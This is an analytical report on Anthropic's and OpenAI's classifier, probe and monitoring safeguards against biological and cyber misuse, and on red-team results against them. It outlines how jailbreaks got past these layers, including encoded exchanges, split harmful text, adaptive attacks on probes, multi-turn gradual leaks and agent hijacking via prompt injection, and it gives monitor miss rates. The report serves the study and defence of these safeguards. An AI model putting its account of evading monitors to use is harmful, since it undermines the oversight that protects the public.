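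A likely reason for the difference is that a chatbot has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer, so the real meaning should leave traces in its activations even when the text looks innocent. The text classifier has to decode the disguise by itself. In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines both scores:

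final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If a disguise lowers the classifier's score to −2 but the probe's score is 4, the final score is 1.3, which corresponds to a 79% probability of harm.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, independently supports this kind of combination. The researchers used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In their system, the probe classifies clear cases and only uncertain ones go to a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to the language model, the system made fewer errors than either method alone, though the margins of error are wide. In a separate result, a combined system beat the language model alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the design, which makes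 Anthropic's 20,000-token cut-off more of a concern. Their methods also did little against attackers who adapted to the defence.

This last finding bears on Anthropic's statement that probes are "harder to fool" because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal representations. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a counterexample, a simple probe on one middle layer that blocked 89 of 100 plainly harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts modified by an adaptive attack. Anthropic's probe uses every layer and has held up much better against human attackers, so it may well be harder to fool than that one. But attackers can sometimes manipulate activations, and in Anthropic's system an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the text classifier.

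### Results for the four versions

The first version in the paper's comparison is Anthropic's later implementation of the 2025 design, not the exact system from the public challenge. The table sets this version's filtering compute at 100.

| Version | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
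| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last row shows the final system, which Cunningham and colleagues call "production-grade". The paper has a different abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, which uses that term for the version with two text classifiers. The 0.036% refusal rate and 5.4-fold reduction in computation given there therefore describe that version, not the final system.

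The reduction in computation is the most solid result. The final system escalates about 5.5% of traffic and its first check adds almost no computation, so in the units of the earlier example it uses an average of 0.055 × 3 = 0.165. That is about an eighth of the 1.3 units for two text classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same saving. The final system also uses more than 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, whereas the first published system added 23.7%. The same filter would add a larger percentage on a model that needs less computation to run.

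Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours' work. They were better prepared than earlier participants because Anthropic had started giving out sample questions with grading rubrics. The top reward had also risen to $35,000. One success is too few to rank the versions with confidence. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final system is probably better than the old design, but the data don't show that it is better than the two versions in between.

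Anthropic's statement that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on requiring passing answers to all eight questions. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability yielded answers to at least six of the eight, so it would count under that definition.

Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's 2024 prototype, but that system refused 44% of Claude.ai traffic. By January 2026, Anthropic had achieved a similar result with a filter that customers would hardly notice. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, incorrectly describes the later result as the first time that Anthropic's defences had held universal jailbreaks to zero.

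The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system processes live traffic but doesn't act on it. Anthropic ran the filter this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but most of the drop came before the redesign. The later version with separate input and output classifiers had already reduced the rate to 0.073%, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

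The rate also applies only to the list of forbidden content in use at the time. Even with an accurate filter that takes little compute, a developer still has to decide how much harmless science to block. When Anthropic released the more capable Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. After an August update, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

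### What the government testers contributed

Cunningham and colleagues thank UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, for red-teaming "various versions" of the system. They don't say which versions were tested, what access the testers had or what the results were. The figures for attempts and hours in the comparison come from Anthropic's bounty programme, not from government testing.

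There is better evidence that government testing influenced the design. Anthropic says the encoded-exchange jailbreak "prompted" it to restructure its safeguards, and an exchange classifier is meant to solve that sort of problem. But Anthropic's September 2025 account never mentions exchange classifiers, and the paper credits Anthropic's own further testing with finding the old system's weaknesses. The government testers also split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces, much like the paper's reconstruction attacks, but Anthropic links that method to targeted improvements in its filters, not to the restructuring. It is reasonable to think the institutes' work led to the exchange classifier, but no public document confirms it.

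No bounty participant got passing answers to all eight questions from the version with two text classifiers. However, according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't name these experts. The government testers are obvious candidates because they had built automated tools by then, but the description could fit others. The paper reports no comparable expert test of the final version.

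### After the paper

The upgraded system went into service earlier in 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, published that June. Anthropic has kept changing its classifiers, so the 1,736 hours apply to only one version. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it usually runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change. Its standing bounty paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025.

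According to the same report, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025. Bounty participants and outside testers had found jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped. It had also put less emphasis on slower monitoring after the fact because the results weren't useful enough to act on, so it relied more on the real-time classifiers.

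Those classifiers protect only the traffic they run on, and improving the probe or the exchange classifier does not change that. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside workers converse with models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, so this was less risky than leaving the public service unfiltered.

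Attackers have also become faster. In October 2026, an update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compared a new automated red-teaming system with the best human submissions from that year's bounties, using eight questions for each of three generations of production classifiers for biological weapons. The automated system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic built the system to find weaknesses before anyone else does, and it hasn't yet published the details or said how many of the attacks were universal. Even so, the hours people need to break a filter are now a poor guide to how long it would last against an attacker with similar tools.

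## OpenAI's biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI also uses a lightweight check to decide which conversations get a more compute-intensive one. The first check only detects whether the subject is biology, and the second assesses harm. OpenAI built this system for ChatGPT Agent, a July 2025 product that browses the web and runs programs for its user, and used it again for GPT-5 three weeks later.

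OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could do this and added the safeguards as a precaution. It worked out with outside biosecurity experts how someone might turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon, and concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. OpenAI therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks and on users who repeatedly try to misuse the model.

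### Two checks and a ban

OpenAI sorts biological content into three groups. "Weaponization" is help with almost no legitimate use. "High-risk dual use" is practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, some of which vaccine researchers also need. "Low-risk dual use" is general scientific explanation. OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse all weaponization requests and to withhold detailed, usable instructions on dual-use topics.

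The monitoring system enforces the same categories from outside the model. A fast classifier checks whether text concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers) assigns it to a category, and the system blocks anything in the two dangerous ones. These checks run on all ChatGPT Agent traffic and cover the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer. The first check has a simpler job than Anthropic's because a topic is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose. However, it also sends harmless biology text, such as students' homework, to the reasoning model, which takes more compute to run.

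| Stage | What it has to detect | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Any biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization or high-risk dual use | 83.8% | 64.7% |
| Account enforcement | Users trying to create a biological threat | not given | not given |

The two recall figures come from different tests, so they can't be multiplied to show that the whole system catches about 80% of attacks. OpenAI measured the topic classifier on text that resembled real traffic, after choosing a threshold that caught at least 95% of the biology content. It measured the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set that included borderline dual-use cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor probably misses far fewer than 16% of ordinary dangerous requests, but the hard set may be a fair guide to how it performs against skilled attackers.

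Precision is the share of a classifier's flags that are correct. About a quarter of what the topic classifier sent on had nothing to do with biology, which wastes little besides computing time. A wrong flag from the reasoning monitor is worse because it blocks a legitimate user. About 35% of what the monitor flagged in the hard set was safe, and OpenAI accepts that the system will sometimes interfere with harmless work. The monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the safe examples if half the test set was dangerous, or about 5% if a tenth was. OpenAI publishes neither the dangerous share of the test set nor a false positive rate for real traffic, whereas Anthropic has published refusal rates for each version of its classifiers.

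For account enforcement, OpenAI combines automated detection with human reviewers who know about biological threats. It bans offenders, tries to stop them from opening new accounts and may report extreme cases to the police. In its one published test, OpenAI ran two days of red-teamers' traffic through this process. Every active red-teamer was sent to human review, and the reviewers banned them all. This is a good result against people who attack the product constantly, but it gives little idea of how the process would handle someone who asks one careful question a week.

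OpenAI used the same two monitoring models for GPT-5 and, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), didn't test them again, so the recall figures in the card are from July. Reusing a component that works is reasonable, but GPT-5 is a different model, and the monitor's recall on its answers could be higher or lower.

OpenAI promised full coverage only for GPT-5's reasoning models, not for the faster model that answers most questions. OpenAI's first fast "Instant" model to count as High in biology came in 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant*. By then OpenAI had extended conversation monitoring and account enforcement to cybersecurity, as its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* shows.

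### Safe completions

GPT-5's training changed more than the monitoring around it did. OpenAI trained its earlier models to either answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a request's wording can change which of these a model does. o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, refused a technical question about setting off fireworks remotely when it sounded like a demand for instructions, but answered the same question in full when it sounded like an engineering problem.

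Safe-completion training judges the answer and not the request. It starts with examples from a model that has OpenAI's safety policy in front of it. From these, the new model learns to choose between answering in full, answering in general terms, and declining with a reason and an alternative. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives a score for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

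Grading models assign both numbers, which run from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks a question whose answer has both harmless and dangerous uses. A complete answer, including the dangerous detail, might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that directs the user to safe resources might get 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give this kind of answer.

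As a side effect, the formula can reward an answer that slightly breaks the policy more than a bare refusal. Such an answer, with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, earns 0.45, well above the refusal's score, so it matters a lot how accurately the graders score borderline answers. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity, which is now based on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model should still refuse a user who openly states a harmful intent, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

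Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and differed from each other only in safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5's reasoning model, which also differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt, and another model graded the answers.

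GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison of two models, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts but not on malicious ones, and safety was slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, the category that includes biological weapons. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably mild. GPT-5's gain on malicious prompts may come more from its being a better model than from the new training.

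The results on 620 biology prompts look similar. The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe, and safe completions added roughly half a point of helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5, however, was substantially safer than o3. The grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The best-supported safety benefit is probably that unsafe answers are less harmful, because the controlled pair showed the same shift on the wider set of prompts.

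Human reviewers broadly agreed with the grading model. Without seeing OpenAI's policy, they compared answers to 2,000 prompts related to illegal activity. In the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on more useful safe answers, though its method keeps the boundary between answering and refusing and only makes refusals more constructive.

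All these prompts came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles people who work at breaking it. To test that, OpenAI used the hardest prompts from biosafety specialists who had attacked ChatGPT Agent. Without the monitor, GPT-5's reasoning model responded safely to 92.1% of them, compared with 87.9% for ChatGPT Agent and 82.9% for o3. The comparison favours GPT-5 and o3 because the prompts were aimed at ChatGPT Agent. On a second set, of risky prompts that resembled real traffic, GPT-5 scored 95.7% and ChatGPT Agent 96.9%. GPT-5 still failed on some prompts in both sets, so safe completions did not remove the need for the monitor.

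### Jailbreaks within a day of launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Within a day, at least three groups claimed to have made it give instructions for explosive devices, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. NeuralTrust reported success after three messages and Tenable after four. A third company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 a safety score of 13.6% without a safety-related system prompt (standing instructions from the model's deployer) and 57.1% with a basic one.

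All three companies sell security products and were publicising their own findings, and NeuralTrust and Tenable asked about crude devices. Still, OpenAI didn't dispute the claims in its reply to SC Media. It said that it takes steps to reduce malicious use and keeps improving its safeguards.

The biology monitor was not involved, because the conversations were about explosives. The reports do count against safe completions, since OpenAI designed that method for requests whose purpose is hidden. The method may have failed because the reward applies to one answer at a time. A user who asks for slightly more detail with each message may collect several answers that each look acceptable. OpenAI also lists this kind of gradual leak as a remaining risk for biology.

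Microsoft's red team had found much the same weakness before the release. It rated GPT-5 as highly resistant to generic single-message jailbreaks, but found that tailored attacks over several messages occasionally worked. It also thought such attacks took a lot of effort, which is hard to reconcile with two successes in a day.

### The other testing campaigns

OpenAI puts the outside testing of GPT-5 at more than 5,000 hours, by over 400 people. That total covers every subject, including violent attacks and prompt injection. A month later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gave "5000+ hours" as the time spent stress-testing its biological safeguards. The system card is more detailed and more likely to be right, so the hours for biology alone were probably much lower. The two cards describe these campaigns against the biological safeguards:

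| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety specialists | ChatGPT Agent | 16 people | 16 of 179 submissions above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT Agent | 40 hours | Three partial weaknesses |
| Biologists | GPT-5 through the API | 19 people, about 380 hours | 46 reports, 3 of practical use to an attacker |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 through the API | 80 hours | Several partial weaknesses and a possible full bypass with much worse answers |
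| Gray Swan participants | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports (0.98%) |

(The API is the interface through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products.)

The specialists who attacked ChatGPT Agent considered 110 of their submissions unsafe. They sent another 69 that they thought were safe but worth reviewing, 25 of them because the product had refused harmless questions. The 16 submissions in the reported result come from all 179, not just the 110, and aren't necessarily failures. For each of the 16, OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided after review that its policy allowed the content, but it doesn't say how many fell into each group.

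In the API campaign, most of the 46 reports contained some forbidden material, but only three had anything specific enough to help with a weapon. The monitor would have blocked all three, according to OpenAI. OpenAI also checked 60 of the Gray Swan successes, ten for each of six kinds of jailbreak. The monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two were grading mistakes. Even if the sample were random, the true miss rate could be as high as 5% with no misses in 58. OpenAI says that testers in its own campaigns had faced a prototype of the monitoring system, so they may have had little chance to adapt to the final one.

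FAR.AI found ChatGPT Agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the defence relies heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use. An attacker who defeats that monitoring removes much of the protection. FAR.AI also saw an advantage in the approach, because a monitor with access to the model's reasoning has more information than one that receives only the answer.

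OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT Agent helped novices. People with scientific training outside biology took hour-long quizzes on producing two biological agents, with and without the product. Average scores for one biological agent were 50.5% with the product and 44.7% without it. For the other, they were 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. OpenAI cites this result as evidence that gradual leaks pose little risk. But it had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and its own threat model assumes weeks or months of questioning. An hour-long quiz can't rule out a moderate benefit, or a larger one that builds up over time.

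### Working with UK AISI from May to August

UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks. It had more chance to adapt its attacks than any of these testers, because OpenAI kept giving it repaired versions to test. Testing began in May 2025 on o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

OpenAI gave a government evaluator access to safeguard prototypes, helpful-only models, policy guidance, the monitor's chain of thought, and versions of the system with chosen safeguards, including bans, switched off.

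Testers could see from the monitor's reasoning why an attempt had failed, while an ordinary attacker has to guess. With one layer switched off, they could also attack the others separately. For example, they could find a weakness in the monitor without first getting past the model's refusals.

The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again, sometimes in a configuration OpenAI had built to follow up an earlier finding. By the release of ChatGPT Agent in July, four rounds had produced seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI reported that it had patched all seven. OpenAI supplied the forbidden questions for the tests, but it doesn't say how many of them the model had to answer for an attack to count as universal.

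UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports over the whole period. OpenAI says some led to engineering changes in the product, some to corrections in how the system enforced OpenAI's policies, and others to extra classifier training on particular weaknesses. OpenAI also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks, some from people and some from automated tools, to improve the monitoring and measure the improvement. It hasn't published those measurements or the number of repairs of each kind.

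The configuration faults are the best argument for testing the complete product. UK AISI found ways to get harmful content into or out of the service without triggering moderation. The classifier never received this content, so more training wouldn't have helped, and a laboratory test of its recall wouldn't have revealed the problem. Anthropic's first bug bounty uncovered a similar fault in software that kept delivering text after the classifier had flagged it.

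UK AISI was still finding jailbreaks when GPT-5 came out. Several got past the model's trained refusals without making its answers worse, but the monitor flagged the outputs. One got past every layer of the biological safeguards, and GPT-5 launched before it was fixed. OpenAI wrote on release day that it was patching this jailbreak. It believed that anyone developing it on an ordinary account would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned.

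OpenAI reports that UK AISI similarly concluded in its final assessment that the full system had become substantially stronger. UK AISI found that, towards the end of testing, finding a universal attack that evaded the system took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags, so usage monitoring would probably catch anyone who tried.

The Gray Swan campaign provides some evidence for this argument, since the system blocked participants every four messages on average. But UK AISI tested with bans switched off, so nobody measured how far a real attacker would have got before losing the account. OpenAI also doesn't say how many flags the testers set off. An attacker could also spread the attempts over many accounts, which OpenAI's threat model anticipates.

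The bigger gap is that people set off the flags while developing a jailbreak, so someone who copies an attack that already evades every layer might set off none. OpenAI then has to find the attack by other means, such as its bug bounty or a search of social media, and fix the system quickly.

Bans are also harder to apply in the API, because OpenAI's customer there is a company whose own users may be the attackers. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an optional label that lets a company tell its users apart, so that OpenAI can block one without cutting off the rest. OpenAI may withdraw access from a company that keeps sending dangerous requests and won't use the label.

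### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI tested a different part of ChatGPT Agent's security and used two new vulnerabilities to hijack the agent about half the time. The attack could have let an outsider control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. By OpenAI's account, CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, although CyberScoop attributed that misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* classes agent hijacking as a type of prompt injection. This attack wasn't a jailbreak, because the user was the victim and the attacker wasn't seeking forbidden information. The biology monitor would have had nothing to flag, and banning the account would have punished the user. The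 problem isn't limited to OpenAI. In a later public competition, participants hijacked all 13 of the leading models tested at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

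## OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

Besides protecting users from outsiders who hijack their agents, OpenAI has to deal with users who want its models to attack someone else's systems. This misuse is harder to police than help with biological weapons, because attackers and defenders start with the same work. A security engineer who wants to fix a program and a criminal who wants to break into it both search it for flaws. Either may then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, because the engineer needs one to prove that the flaw is serious. Their requests can be word for word the same. They differ in who owns the program and what happens to the results, and a classifier can't check either from the conversation.

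OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls cyber work "fundamentally dual-use". OpenAI's outside advisers on cyber risk thought ordinary users should still be able to do much research into software flaws, provided it concerns their own software, open-source code or a laboratory set-up and produces something defensive, such as a patch. The rule is sensible, but a monitor usually has to rely on the user's claim about who owns the software.

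Agents make the problem worse because a cyberattacker can give a model a goal and let it run tools, read the results and try again over hundreds of steps, each of which may look like ordinary programming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that users can also spread individually permissible steps over several sessions, accounts and products.

Long tasks give the defence one advantage. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the attacker's effort grows exponentially. If the safeguards blocked 5% of turns at random and one block ended the task, the attacker would finish a 100-turn task only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). But if the attacker could retry each blocked turn, the same task would take about 105 turns on average, which would do little to deter them. The argument therefore works only if blocks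 have lasting consequences, such as a ban. It fails against a universal jailbreak that works on every turn, which is why OpenAI concentrates on those.

OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 limits cyber work partly by its scale and by how independently the model acts. Users may study security, debug code and look for flaws with the model's help. The policy forbids developing and spreading advanced malware, and it restricts attacks that chain several exploits together and long autonomous searches for flaws.

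### GPT-5.5 and the six-hour jailbreak

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and treated it as having High capability in cybersecurity, the level at which a model removes existing obstacles to running cyberattacks at scale. UK AISI found that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, and estimated that the same attack would take an expert 20 hours. It judged that the model may be able to attack at least small company networks with weak security once someone has gained access to them, although the simulation lacked many of the defences that real networks have. A jailbreak of this model could therefore give an attacker help with carrying out attacks as well as forbidden information.

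The safeguards included the two-stage monitor from ChatGPT Agent, set to detect cybersecurity topics. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended its restrictions to large-scale autonomous searches for flaws and chained exploits, unless the user belonged to a programme for verified defenders.

UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It obtained forbidden content on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic tasks with many turns. This is a stricter standard than some definitions, which require success on only a majority of questions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute also published the finding, so OpenAI is not the only source for it.

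OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. UK AISI couldn't verify that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI doesn't describe the problem.

The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that OpenAI later changed. The original jailbreak may have stopped working before launch, or a small variation of it may still have worked. OpenAI also gives no estimate of how long a new attack on the released version would take. The changes might have raised that time from six hours to several weeks, or they might have blocked one attack and left the next just as easy to find.

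OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside red-teaming campaigns, which is useful evidence that the repairs worked on known attacks. However, this result does not cover UK AISI's jailbreak. Replaying a known jailbreak should take much less time than finding one, so a short delay would probably have been enough to find out whether UK AISI's still worked.

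The same model's safeguards did better in biology. Expert red-teamers got past its trained refusals with sustained effort, but the monitor identified the high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't say how many cyber queries UK AISI used or what access its testers had during the six hours, so the two results are hard to compare closely. CAISI also tested GPT-5.5, but OpenAI reports only CAISI's findings on the model's cyber and biological abilities. For those tests, OpenAI gave CAISI a version that refused fewer cyber requests.

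### The layers around GPT-5.6

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. The main technical addition was a set of activation classifiers for Sol and Terra. Like Anthropic's probes, these detect patterns in the model's activations while it is still generating its response.

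If the patterns indicate that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is really harmful. The system then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The pause avoids a problem with Anthropic's first output classifier, which could only let an answer run or end it. A false alarm now means a short wait for the user, so OpenAI can make the activation classifiers more sensitive. OpenAI has to train them separately for each model, because different models have different activations. It applies the pausing system only to higher-risk uses.

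The two-stage monitor scans every conversation with any of the three models. On Sol and Terra, the first stage combines activation classifiers with the older text classifier, and if any of them flags content, that content goes to the reasoning model in the second stage. Using several classifiers catches more dangerous content but also sends more harmless content to the second stage.

OpenAI tested the complete two-stage system on difficult examples that experts had checked:

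| Recall | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| On prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| On the model's output | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures are probably higher because the system can catch an exchange at either the prompt or the output. Checking both helps much more in biology, which suggests that when the system misses a cyber prompt, it tends to miss the output too. Overall, it missed about 19% of the dangerous cyber examples and 5% of the biological ones. The examples include borderline cases and others that OpenAI's investigators particularly wanted the system to catch, so it probably does better on ordinary misuse. OpenAI doesn't report precision or a false positive rate with these figures, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from a more lenient threshold for cyber work.

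A universal jailbreak makes the monitor's misses happen together, because a disguise that the monitor can't recognise may keep working for the whole task. If misses were independent, a miss rate of 19% would matter little. The chance of the monitor missing five dangerous exchanges in a row would be about 1 in 3,600, and a real attack would need many more than five.

### Bans and trusted access

When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI can watch it more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, remove the strongest cyber functions, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI concedes that this is a "coarse tool", since a professional who tests systems all day may look very much like an attacker.

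The invitation is to apply for Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI also calls Daybreak access. Individuals prove their identity, and organisations apply for their teams. OpenAI then lets them use its models for riskier work, such as confirming that a flaw is exploitable, in environments they have permission to test. It still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Members must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models.

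Trusted access deals with the ownership problem better than any classifier could, because it uses information from outside the conversation. But it also makes verified accounts a target, since an attacker who steals one starts with fewer restrictions than an ordinary user. A member who goes beyond the approved work has the same advantage. OpenAI includes both cases in its threat model for Astra.

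The stricter system also inconvenienced legitimate users more. OpenAI estimated that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, but some of that activity was legitimate. OpenAI expected enough mistaken blocks that it offered users a quick way to retry their prompts on a less capable model. It defended broad access on the grounds that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks, but added that this advantage for defenders might shrink as models improve.

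### 700,000 hours of automated search

Before launch, OpenAI used computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The search combined several methods, including reinforcement learning.

OpenAI tested the jailbreaks on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, to see whether they worked across different tasks and whether they made the model less competent. An attack succeeded only if the model completed the task, which could take hundreds of tool calls. This is a much better measure than counting the forbidden sentences a model produces, because a jailbreak that gets one bad answer and is then blocked would count as a failure.

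| Set-up | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Best jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Best jailbreak, with the initial safeguards | 10.0% |
| Best jailbreak, after repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak left the model almost as capable as before, so nearly all the protection came from blocking. The initial safeguards already stopped most tasks, and the repairs stopped the rest. But the 0% result applies to one attack, which OpenAI had used to guide the repairs. It shows that OpenAI could block the best attack its search had found, and is little evidence of how well the safeguards would block an attack the search had missed.

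Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They could see live classifier labels and the monitor's chain of thought. They checked whether an attack worked on several examples, and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch.

### UK AISI finds universal jailbreaks in every round

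UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI changed the system in response to each set of findings. The institute had access to the monitor's chain of thought, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and live feedback from the classifiers.

In every round of testing up to launch, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long agentic tasks, including finding flaws and developing exploits. They also appeared to preserve its performance on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skills. OpenAI doesn't state how many queries a jailbreak had to work on to count as universal in these tests.

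By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. This wording is more cautious than its statement that it had mitigated everything the private testers found. UK AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks, and OpenAI included this expectation in its system card.

These results are much worse than those of the 2025 biological tests, after which UK AISI concluded that a successful attack was hard to develop and likely to be noticed. OpenAI reports no similar conclusion for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. The institute's success also weakens the evidence from the automated search. If experts could find several attacks in hours after a search of that size, the search probably missed whole families of attacks, unless the experts' inside information made the difference. It's hard to tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't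 say how much its automated attackers knew about GPT-5.6's safeguards.

### Why Astra's strongest functions went to a small group

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. Reaching this level made it much harder to rely on the argument that the model helped defenders more than attackers.

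OpenAI's experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. It produced a working attack on a version that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and adapted it to the official release in another 12. Irregular, a security company, found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The Critical rating therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests. Treating the model as Critical was still prudent, because OpenAI had seen it break into a current browser.

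OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would allow advanced cyber work first for a small group of testers, and then for verified defenders through a less restricted form of access called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. It chose to block a lot of legitimate work while it learned to distinguish that work from attacks.

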